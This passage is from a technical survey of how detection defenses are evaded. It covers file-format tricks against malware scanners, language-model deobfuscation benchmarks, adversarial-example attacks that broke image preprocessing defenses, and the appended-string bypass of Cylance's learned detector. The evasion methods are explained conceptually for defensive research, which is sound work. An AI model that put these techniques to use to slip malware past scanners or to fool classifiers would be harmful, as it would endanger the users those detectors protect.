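Attackers can also evade a scanner without disguising any code. Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, altered only the parts of a file that describe its type or structure. In what they call chameleon attacks, the scanner mistakes the file for another type. In werewolf attacks, it gets the type right but parses the contents differently from the program that opens the file. They found 45 such attacks using five simple, well-known viruses, and all 36 scanners they tested were vulnerable to both kinds.

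A scanner can't rely on the official definition of a file format, because other programs don't follow it. Given the same damaged archive, GNU tar extracted the contents with a warning, while 7-Zip failed. File Roller also failed, even though it uses GNU tar. A scanner on a mail server would have to reproduce the behavior of every program its users might have, including the bugs, and be updated whenever one of those programs changed. It can't reject all irregular files either, since up to 68% of Windows executables have structural anomalies.

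Handley and colleagues chose to rewrite network traffic into a standard form, but Jana and Shmatikov argue that for files "normalization is no easier than parsing", because the normalizer has to interpret a file before it can rewrite it. If it misreads the file, it may remove something the user needs or leave the virus in place. A filter that decodes an encoded prompt has much the same problem.

Some mismatches disappear when the scanner runs on the user's computer. After the user extracts an archive, for example, the scanner can check the resulting files without interpreting the archive. This doesn't work for a Word document, whose contents stay inside the program that opens it. Jana and Shmatikov propose that such programs first interpret a file in a component with few privileges, then pass the result to the scanner before using it. It also helps if the scanner and the program share code.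 ClamAV read gzip files with a library with origins similar to the gzip program's, so both interpreted files in effectively the same way, and two of the attacks failed against ClamAV.

The problem has since reappeared in machine learning. Google's Magika classifier identifies file types so that each file can go to a suitable malware detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that changing a handful of bytes made Magika send common types of malware file to the wrong detector. The attack also worked on the version Google had in production.

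### From code to behavior

Unpacking remained a routine first stage in antivirus software, and by 2015, according to Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, nearly all products did some general unpacking before applying signatures. Some companies also treated packing itself as evidence of malware. Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) reports that Peter Morley of McAfee argued in 2005 that a file with a blacklisted packer, or several layers of packing, must be very suspicious. This approach avoids having to unpack the file, but it can also flag legitimate software whose makers use packers to protect their code from copying.

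Detection moved toward monitoring what programs do when they run. OmniUnpack, a 2007 system by Martignoni, Christodorescu and Jha, all of whom had worked on normalizers, monitored a program's memory and called an antivirus scanner when newly written code was about to run. Other detectors look for suspicious actions. Sharma and Sahay's examples are attempts to modify other programs or the part of a disk that starts the computer. Such actions look the same however the attacker has disguised the code. But behavioral detectors raise more false alarms and can detect only what a program does while they are monitoring it, so signatures remained in use alongside them.

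Normalization proper was used in the laboratory, where an analyst can spend hours on one file. In *Experiences in malware binary deobfuscation*, Saidi, Porras and Yegneswaran used general rules to undo the obfuscation in Conficker C and Hydraq, two malware programs from 2009, and recovered readable code for both. They note that this was often a separate task that remained after unpacking.

### Language models as deobfuscators

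Language models can rewrite disguised code without a hand-written rule for each disguise. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests this on pseudocode, an approximate reconstruction of a program's source code from its machine code. The researchers applied six kinds of obfuscation in all 63 possible combinations. Because pseudocode can't run, they measured how well a model had preserved the meaning with a similarity score:

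S = 0.55 · S_emb + 0.45 · S_jac

A separate language model converts the original and restored code into numerical representations, and S_emb is the similarity between them. S_jac is the overlap between the two versions of the code in features such as inputs, function calls and return values. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that the model restored 63% of the functions correctly.

With all six obfuscations combined, DeepSeek-R1's output scored 62.89% for similarity in meaning to the original code, compared with 58.30% for a smaller model trained specifically for the task. The results for single obfuscations are more informative because they include a baseline. Code with fake branches scored 71.04% before any model processed it. Qwen2.5-Coder raised this to 73.34%, while DeepSeek-R1 lowered it to 69.38% but cut the estimated effort of reading the code by 63%. The models made the code much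 simpler, but not much closer in measured meaning to the original. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Earlier results on JavaScript were similar. In *JsDeObsBench* (2025), language models simplified disguised malware better than older tools, but their output was valid and ran correctly less often than when they worked on ordinary code. GPT-4o's safety filter also rejected some requests to deobfuscate malicious code. The type of disguise still matters. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) reports that encrypting a program's text had little effect on two models, while rewriting the order in which its code runs caused most of the loss in accuracy.

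These language models are a poor fit for a signature scanner, which needs every variant to come out in exactly the same form. They are more useful for explaining what a program does. In *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, Xuan (2026) reports that an agent found 85.7% of the attack techniques that experts had documented in a set of malware programs, plus an average of 10.5 unreported techniques per program. Attackers can adapt to this too, and *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) already covers attacks on reverse engineering that uses language models.

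Unpackers still need constant maintenance. In *The hunt for ntcrypt*, the security company ReversingLabs describes continually extending its product to handle new packer formats. The hardest cases involve virtualization, in which the obfuscator translates a program into instructions for an invented computer and adds an interpreter to run them. The original machine code never reappears in memory, so an ordinary unpacker has nothing to capture. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) still ranks this among the most powerful forms of obfuscation. Virtualized programs are often too long for a standard language model to process at once, so the researchers split the code into smaller units and trained a model to identify the main parts of the interpreter. This helps an analyst follow the program but doesn't restore the original code.

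## Image transformation defenses and how they were broken, 2017–2025

Preprocessing looked more promising for images than for programs, because a photograph of a dog can lose a lot of detail and still be recognizable, while changing one instruction can stop a program from working. A defender could alter every image a little, without working out what an attacker had done to it, and hope to remove the attack's effect.

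An adversarial example is an image x′ that looks like an ordinary image x but makes a classifier, a program that labels images, give the wrong label. Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each label from the brightness values of the pixels. Small changes can fool them partly because an image has so many values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker moves each value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by about 15, although nobody would notice the difference in the image. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

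To find the right direction for each value, attackers use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the classifier's error would grow if each value rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Compression, resizing and squeezing

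In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried five transformations on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The three simple ones were cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and reducing each color from 256 brightness levels to 8. The fourth, total variance minimization, discards a random half of the pixel values and fills the gaps with the smoothest picture that fits the rest. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, so none of the pixels the attacker changed remain.

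The undefended network labeled 76% of ordinary images correctly, but the attacks nearly always fooled it. Cropping raised its accuracy on attacked images to between 40% and 60%, and the two more elaborate methods to between 30% and 40%. Guo and colleagues then retrained networks on transformed images, and their best combination reached about 71% on images prepared against an ordinary network. When the attacker had the retrained network but didn't know about the transformation, accuracy was at most about 50%. These tests were all static, but the researchers expected quilting and total variance minimization to hold up against better-informed attackers too, because both are random and neither has a gradient that an attacker can easily compute.

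*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler random change. The defense enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position on a black 331 by 331 square, which gives 12,528 possible results. It was tested on images that all the undefended networks labeled correctly. With no attack, the defense lowered the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, from 100% to 97.3%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong multi-step method, lowered the network's accuracy to 0% without the defense but only to 96.9% with it. This attack looks for the smallest change that works, so the altered image is probably barely inside the wrong category, and almost any disturbance can move it back into the right one.

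Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defense and prepared images against 21 of the possible patterns. Accuracy fell to 62.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 32.8% against a strong version of FGSM. They called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" and did not try one. Their defense, combined with a network trained on adversarial examples, came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

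Feature squeezing, by contrast, is a filter. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies with fewer brightness levels or smoother detail. If f(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels, the score for a simplified copy s(x) is

score = Σ | f(x)ᵢ − f(s(x))ᵢ |, summed over all labels i.

If the classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a dog and 10% of being a cat, but gives the simplified copy 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The threshold for ImageNet was about 1.21, so the filter would reject this image. The best filters detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST (handwritten digits) and about 85% on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). They wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary images on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet. Detection varied a lot between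 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the filter detected every successful example from some Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 21% of those from FGSM, which makes larger changes.

Squeezing, like lower-casing a prompt, maps many inputs to one. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes most small changes. But if an attacker raises a value from 0.49 to 0.51, it rounds to 1 instead of 0, which is the largest change possible. Photographs have many in-between values. If these were spread evenly and rounded to eight levels, an attacker who could move each value by 0.03 could push about a fifth of them up to the next level. Rounding therefore doesn't meet the condition that g(t(x)) = g(x) for every disguise t.

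He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested squeezing against an adaptive attacker and found a successful change for every image they tried, even against the combined filter. Rounding raised the average distortion they needed (the square root of the summed squared changes) from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10. Smoothing did not cause a similar increase. Evading the combined filter on CIFAR-10 took a distortion of 0.601, less than evading rounding alone.

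Xu and colleagues replied that a stricter threshold and a better MNIST classifier reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 68%. When they also limited the change in each pixel value to 0.3, the rate fell to 1%. They added that the attack took about 20 seconds per image, about 60 times as long as the ordinary version. A random rounding threshold cut the 68% rate to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible thresholds raised it to 46.5%, but the images often looked visibly strange. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) then used stronger settings of existing attacks to get past the filter on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

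### Estimating the missing gradient

Rounding interferes with gradient attacks because it usually removes small changes to the input. If a value rises from 0.30 to 0.31, it still rounds to 0, so the classifier's output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, an effect that *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls gradient masking. Changes that fool the classifier still exist, and the paper warns against taking a failed search as evidence that there are fewer of them.

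Athalye and colleagues studied defenses that hide the gradient, which can happen in three ways. The defense may include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. It may be random, so that a gradient computed for one run is wrong for the next. Or it may chain so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

For a step such as rounding or compression, the attacker can run the image through the real preprocessor g, then compute the gradient as if g had changed nothing:

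∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Each estimate is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The method depends on g(x) ≈ x, which defenders also want because they need to keep harmless images intact. The attacker's approximation tends to be better when the transformation changes the image less.

For a random defense, the attacker averages the gradient over several random transformations t. This works because the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients:

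∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The attacker doesn't have to process all 12,528 of Xie and colleagues' patterns at once, because a fresh sample at each step gives a good estimate of the average. If the obstacle is a long chain of computations, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine learning conference that were claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table shows the results for four defenses that change the input. PixelDefend uses an image-generating model to replace an image with a similar but more probable one, and thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros.

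| Defense | Images | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest transformation of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |

Athalye and colleagues' attack on random resizing succeeded every time, even though they counted it as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. They acknowledged that quilting might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know its exact details. They only partially broke Defense-GAN, which also regenerates the image before classifying it. Their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

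The two defenses that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked images. The better-known version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Adding PixelDefend did not improve this, and adding thermometer encoding made it worse. The new attack reduced the reported accuracy of the thermometer combination from 80% to 30%. The developers had trained the combined defense against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a strong one.

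In the original results for this combination, images prepared against a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended network reduced it only to 80%. More knowledge should never make an attacker less successful, so the second attack must have been failing for technical reasons. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs, such as a one-step attack that does better than a multi-step one, or an attack that still fails when it can change the image without limit.

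### Adaptive tests that were too weak

These results changed how researchers tested defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then reduced the accuracy of all 13 recent defenses they examined, most of which had passed such tests, without needing new technical tools. The researchers who proposed these defenses had usually reused an attack that worked against an earlier defense without properly adapting it to their own.

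Three of the defenses show what went wrong with preprocessing specifically. One uses a Fourier-type transform to describe an image as a sum of waves, then compresses it by keeping only the largest waves. Its developers tested it only on old adversarial examples and reported more than 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 altered pixels, although altering 25 can be enough to make people read a digit differently. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the preprocessor and classifier together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a classifier with no defense.

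Mixup inference blends the input with random other images and averages the classifier's answers. Its developers tested it with an adaptive attack and reported that the defense raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 42.5% to about 57%. But they had attacked several times without properly accounting for the blending and then averaged the resulting images, and averaging failed attacks mostly produces another failed attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the gradient computation at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as without the defense.

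ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, much like total variance minimization. Its developers had tested it against attacks that approximated the missing gradient but did not average over the random deletions. Averaging across 40 deletions reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the 40% or more that adversarial training gives alone. However, even without preprocessing, attacks could not push the classifier's accuracy below 10%, which suggests that training on damaged images had made it a little more robust.

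Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly automates them with a program that searches through combinations of known techniques. On 24 defenses, the program did as well as or better than the standard automated test, and for 10 of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. Defenders can therefore get a stronger first test with little effort, but the program may still miss a weakness that requires a new technique.

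Some researchers kept trying to defend models by hiding gradients. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) acknowledges that earlier transformations had failed and proposes one that adds strong adversarial noise computed on a second network. Attacks that approximated the gradient worked when computing the noise took one or two steps, but almost never when it took more than four, because the approximation errors built up. Xiao and Zheng also tried a wide range of other attacks without success. This is better evidence of robustness than a static test provides, but the defense could still fail if someone found a better approximation.

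An attacker can also target a preprocessor that is itself a neural network and make it damage the image. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the average distance between attacked images and the originals rose from 7.51 before cleaning to 18.68 after, so the cleaning step had added more noise than it removed.

### Limits on randomness and detection

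Random preprocessing also disturbs harmless images, so developers usually train the classifier to cope with the disturbance, as Guo and colleagues did. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao et al., 2022) shows that this creates a more basic problem, because the defense becomes less effective as the classifier learns to ignore the random changes. If the classifier f ignores the transformation completely, then f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every transformation t. This includes adversarial examples, so any attack that fools the classifier alone also fools the defended one.

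A transformation that the classifier has not learned to ignore may still disrupt attacks, but it also causes mistakes on ordinary images. Quilting, for example, severely reduced accuracy on ordinary images before Guo and colleagues retrained the network. The defender can choose a point between the two extremes but can't fully avoid the trade-off.

Defenders can also change the classifier itself by training it on attacks that survive random transformations. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that such training made classifiers slightly more robust, with gains of 3.7% on CIFAR-10, 2.5% on MNIST, and 1.1% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

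Detection seems easier, since a filter only has to notice that something is wrong and doesn't have to recover the right label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a system either labels an image correctly or rejects it, even when an attacker has changed the image by up to a distance ε, and that it accepts ordinary images. Someone could turn it into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2:

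1. Take an image x′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from an original x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts. There must be at least one, since x itself is within that distance.
3. Return the label of the accepted image. It is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system must have labeled it correctly.

The search would take far too long, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast detector that works. It does provide a way to check published claims, because a working detector would imply that a very robust classifier exists and that researchers could in principle build it from the same amount of data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. The tests of those 12 detectors were probably too weak.

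### Purification with diffusion models

From 2022, researchers had a much more powerful tool for regenerating images, the diffusion model. This is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses one in a defense called DiffPure. DiffPure adds a small amount of noise to the image, which should drown out the attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise before the image goes to the classifier.

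*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that with too little noise, the attack survives, and with too much, the image loses its content. In theory, more noise makes an attacked image and its original harder to tell apart, so the diffusion model should restore both to similar pictures, bringing g(x′) closer to g(x). But noise also makes a picture of a wolf harder to tell from one of a husky, so the model may restore the wrong animal. Later methods use the input image to guide the restoration, which helps keep its content but might also bring back part of the attack.

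The DiffPure paper introduced a way to compute the full gradient through the noise removal and used it in adaptive attacks on the defense. DiffPure still did much better than earlier purification methods and adversarial training. The paper acknowledged that purification is too slow for tasks that need an immediate answer and doesn't protect against changes to an image's colors.

Later work suggests that these tests, too, had overestimated the defense. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), existing attacks did badly against diffusion purification because gradients vanish or explode, computing them takes too much memory, and the purification is random. Athalye and colleagues had described the first and third of these problems five years earlier as forms of hidden gradient. DiffAttack deals with all three and successfully attacks the defenses. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*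 recommends better settings for both attacks and defenses. According to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), the guided methods still lacked a basic evaluation of this kind in late 2024. Their high reported accuracies are therefore hard to interpret.

Diffusion purification is still a stronger defense than JPEG compression, because an attacker needs much more memory and computation to get past it. But the defender has to run every image through this slow process, including harmless ones.

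### Higher costs and certificates

Image preprocessing often made attacks harder without preventing them. Attackers needed more time to defeat feature squeezing and, when it used rounding, had to make larger changes to the image. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is reasonable for images, where even 20 seconds of computing is negligible. Forcing larger changes is more useful because people may notice them, but He and colleagues judged that the changes they needed were still very small.

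Randomized smoothing offers more than a higher cost. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Two images that are close together have noisy copies that overlap heavily, so a small change to the image can't shift the vote very far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this into a certificate. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change smaller than

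R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here R is a distance of the same kind that He and colleagues measured, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p is an estimate from a limited number of copies, the certificate holds with high confidence rather than complete certainty.

This closes an attack class in the strict sense, but the class is small. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a color image, moves each value by less than half of one brightness level. The attackers in the 2018 tests could often move each value by eight levels. Adding more noise raises the limit only while the classifier can still recognize the noisy copies. Researchers later adapted smoothing to prompts.

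A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, and keeping the same label is a mistake if the change has altered what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), people relabeled images that had been altered in this way, and a classifier with a certified defense agreed with the new labels only 63% of the time. Attackers can also make changes that a certificate doesn't cover. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that Ghiasi and colleagues designed to get past certified defenses.

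## Learned malware detectors and appended content, 2018–2025

Antivirus companies also turned to classifiers that learn from examples. Signatures cover only known malware, and Kaspersky alone detected more than 24 million unique malicious files in 2019 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*). A learned detector can flag a new file that resembles earlier malware. It computes a score from features of the file, such as its text strings and the system functions it calls, and flags the file if the score reaches a threshold. Some detectors work on the raw bytes instead, such as MalConv, a neural network that takes in up to two megabytes of a program.

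Learning from examples gave detectors a new weakness, because harmless content could now offset signs of malware. Suppose a detector adds 3 points if a program encrypts many files, adds 2 if it contacts an unknown server, subtracts 1 for each text string that is common in harmless software, and flags any program that scores 3 or more. A program that does both harmful things scores 5. If its author adds three harmless strings, the score falls to 2 and the program passes, although it does exactly what it did before. A signature scanner that matched the original program would still flag it, because the signature matches whatever the author adds elsewhere.

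A malware writer can add as many bytes to a program as they like, provided it still works, because nobody looks at the bytes, whereas changes to a photograph must be small enough to escape notice. Like an adversarial suffix in a prompt, the added bytes influence the model's output without hiding the harmful part.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber showed that they could get most malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network, by adding a fixed list of text strings from a video game to the end of each file. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible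 to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports success rates of about 85% in the researchers' tests and 50% in Cylance's own. Either rate is high for an attack that takes so little skill, since the attacker can add the same strings to any malware without rewriting the program.

SC Media traces the weakness to Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's files, perhaps because the product had been flagging them by mistake. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the strings worked even on files the product had already classified as malicious.

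Cylance learned of the attack on July 18, the day Skylight published it, and released a patch three days later. The patch added controls to the parser, which extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Only the parser controls are input preprocessing. The other two changes affect which features the model uses and how it uses them.

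Cylance disputed the researchers' term "universal bypass" and declared the vulnerability "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". The center reasonably based this prediction on the model's similarity to neural networks that researchers had fooled in other fields, such as facial recognition, but gave no results from attacks on the patched product. It also knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder. It advised security companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

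### Which additions a preprocessor can remove

A more general repair would delete added content before the detector sees the file. Whether this is possible depends on how the content is connected to the rest of the program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on attacks that use real files:

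1. The attacker has only certain changes available. For example, it may be safe to add code to a program but not to remove any.
2. The changes have to preserve what the program does. No general procedure can prove that two programs are equivalent, so the researchers define this by a set of tests.
3. The result has to look plausible to a human analyst.
4. The attack has to survive preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

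They write the last constraint as

A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ

where z is the original file, T is the attacker's change and Λ is the set of preprocessors that the attacker expects. In other words, no preprocessor finds anything to alter in the attacker's file. If this holds along with the defender's condition, g(t(x)) = g(x), then t(x) = g(x), which means the attacker has submitted the plain form and can succeed only if the detector already gets that wrong. Pierazzi and colleagues' condition is stricter than an attacker needs, however, because an attack can also work if the preprocessor removes some of the added content but leaves enough to fool the detector.

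Preprocessing can undo several earlier attacks. One added entries to the list of permissions that an Android app requests, but a preprocessor can compare the list with the app's code and drop permissions the code never uses. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack that added bytes to the end of Windows programs. The attack made each file 5% larger and fooled three neural networks at least 98% of the time. A preprocessor can counter it by replacing every byte with zero in sections that contain no instructions, but this also removes any genuine evidence in those sections, which may include text strings.

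Content tied into a program's code is harder to remove safely, because a preprocessor must first establish that the program doesn't need it. The 2005 normalizer faced the same problem with junk code. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore added working code from harmless apps to malicious ones. In experiments with 170,000 Android apps, they evaded the DREBIN detector and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to generate.

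Tying content into the program also makes the attack less predictable. Working code depends on other code, which the attacker has to include too. The resulting changes, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, can raise or lower the malicious score, and the attacker generally can't calculate the effect beforehand. Stripping unused content therefore makes the attacker's search more complicated, though in this case the search still took only minutes.

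### Normalizing programs for a learned detector

Lucas and colleagues' own attack replaces or moves working instructions without changing what the program does. Random changes of this kind got no more than four of 100 malicious programs past any of the three networks. When the researchers used the networks' gradients to choose the changes, the best versions of the attack got nearly every program past the networks.

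Among 68 commercial antivirus products, the median number that detected a file fell from 55 to 43 after random changes to the file, and to between 33 and 36 after guided ones. Packing the original files with a common tool raised the median to 59, perhaps because some products treat packing as suspicious.

Malware normalizers were built to undo these kinds of disguise, and Lucas and colleagues explored several defenses, including normalizing programs before classification. Some stopped more than 80% of evasion attempts, but none neutralized the most effective version of the attack. The researchers also expected attackers who knew about the defenses to get around them, for example by using do-nothing instructions that a tool for removing junk code wouldn't recognize. In their survey, Li and colleagues similarly found that cleaning files worked against black-box and gray-box attacks but not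 white-box ones, and that effective defenses often require the defender to know which changes the attacker can make.

Sewak, Sahay and Rathore (2021), in *DRLDO*, trained a program to do the normalizing instead of writing rules for it. The program takes the counts of 1,612 instruction types in a file and lowers them step by step to reverse the effect of added junk. During training, it received a higher reward when the existing detector gave the result a higher probability of being malicious. The detector stayed unchanged. On disguised malware that the detector had scored below 0.5, normalization raised the mean score to about 0.6.

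A later review, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Threat Detection and Protection* (Sewak, Sahay and Rathore, 2022), describes this result as detecting 60% of previously undetectable variants. That doesn't follow from a mean score of 0.6, because the detector would have caught every variant if each had scored 0.6. The instruction counts after normalization did correlate almost perfectly with those of the original malware, which suggests that the system had learned to remove junk instructions. But the researchers reported results only for malicious files. A system trained with rewards for making files look malicious might do the same to harmless ones, so the false positive rate matters more here than for most normalizers. The test variants also came from the researchers' own generator, which disguised programs only by adding instructions.

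### Detectors that additions cannot sway

Instead of removing additions, a defender can build a detector in which they never help the attacker. If a detector's score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the xᵢ are counts of features in the file, added content can only raise the counts. As long as no weight wᵢ is negative, it can't lower the score. In the earlier example, the detector would stop subtracting points for harmless strings. This closes the whole class of additions, whatever their size, but the detector can no longer use signs that a file is harmless.

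*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested two detectors with no negative weights. The simpler one, which counts short sequences of bytes, was immune to additions. The other, a restricted version of MalConv, still let 0.6% of files through. These files were small, and the added content made up half of each modified file. MalConv had learned to treat the filler after the end of a short file as slightly malicious, so replacing it with harmless content lowered the score.

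Networks with several layers were a more serious problem for the non-negative weight defense. Lucas and colleagues found that networks trained with this defense were as vulnerable to an earlier attack as undefended ones. They explain that the defense restricts only the last layer, so an addition to the file can still reduce the values that reach it. *Mal2GCN* (2021) describes a detector with two neural networks, which fully resisted added code only when neither had any negative weights. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a fully restricted network, then loosens the restrictions to improve accuracy.

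Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the general condition. Let φ(P) be the list of features of a program P, f the function that scores them and τ the threshold for flagging a file. Suppose the attacker can turn P into P′ only by changes that never lower a feature, so that φ(P′) ≥ φ(P), and suppose f is monotonic, meaning that a higher feature value never lowers the score. Then for any malware that the detector flags,

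f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ

and the detector flags the altered version too. The proof sets no limit on the number or size of the changes.

The difficulty is finding features whose values an attacker can't lower. Proportions are unsuitable, because adding content to a file reduces the share of everything else. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of system functions it imports. These are hard to reduce without the program's source code. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover malware developers, who have the code, though people who rent malware from them may not.

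The researchers ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had correctly identified, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table compares the 40 features with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Detection quality is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The last column shows the share of malicious files that the detector still caught after all eight attacks.

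| Features | Detector | Detection quality | Files that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hand-picked | Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked | Monotonic network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| EMBER, fragile features removed | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
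| EMBER, learned preprocessing | Monotonic network | 93.0% | 96.0% |

With the hand-picked features, the guarantee reduced the network's detection quality by about 21 percentage points. The ordinary network with the same features also resisted every attack, so most of the practical benefit came from the choice of features. But the ordinary network's resistance has not been proven, and a stronger attacker might evade it. The results for the monotonic network with EMBER features show that restricting the detector is useless when attackers can lower the feature values.

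Removing fragile features gave the best balance in these tests, since it stopped every attack and lowered the random forest's detection quality by only one point. The researchers identified the fragile features using 1,033 example attacks, apparently made with the same software as the test attacks. The result therefore provides little evidence about other kinds of changes.

The learned preprocessing, called ERDALT, combines features so that known attacks can't lower the result. For example, an attacker may be able to replace one system function with another that does the same job. The count of the first function falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can use the sum. This is normalization applied to features instead of code. Gimenez and colleagues prove that ERDALT is robust if each of the attacker's changes always has the same effect on the features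 and the training data includes all of these effects. Real training data is incomplete, and 4% of the files in the test still had a version that evaded detection.

### A certificate for a limited number of bytes

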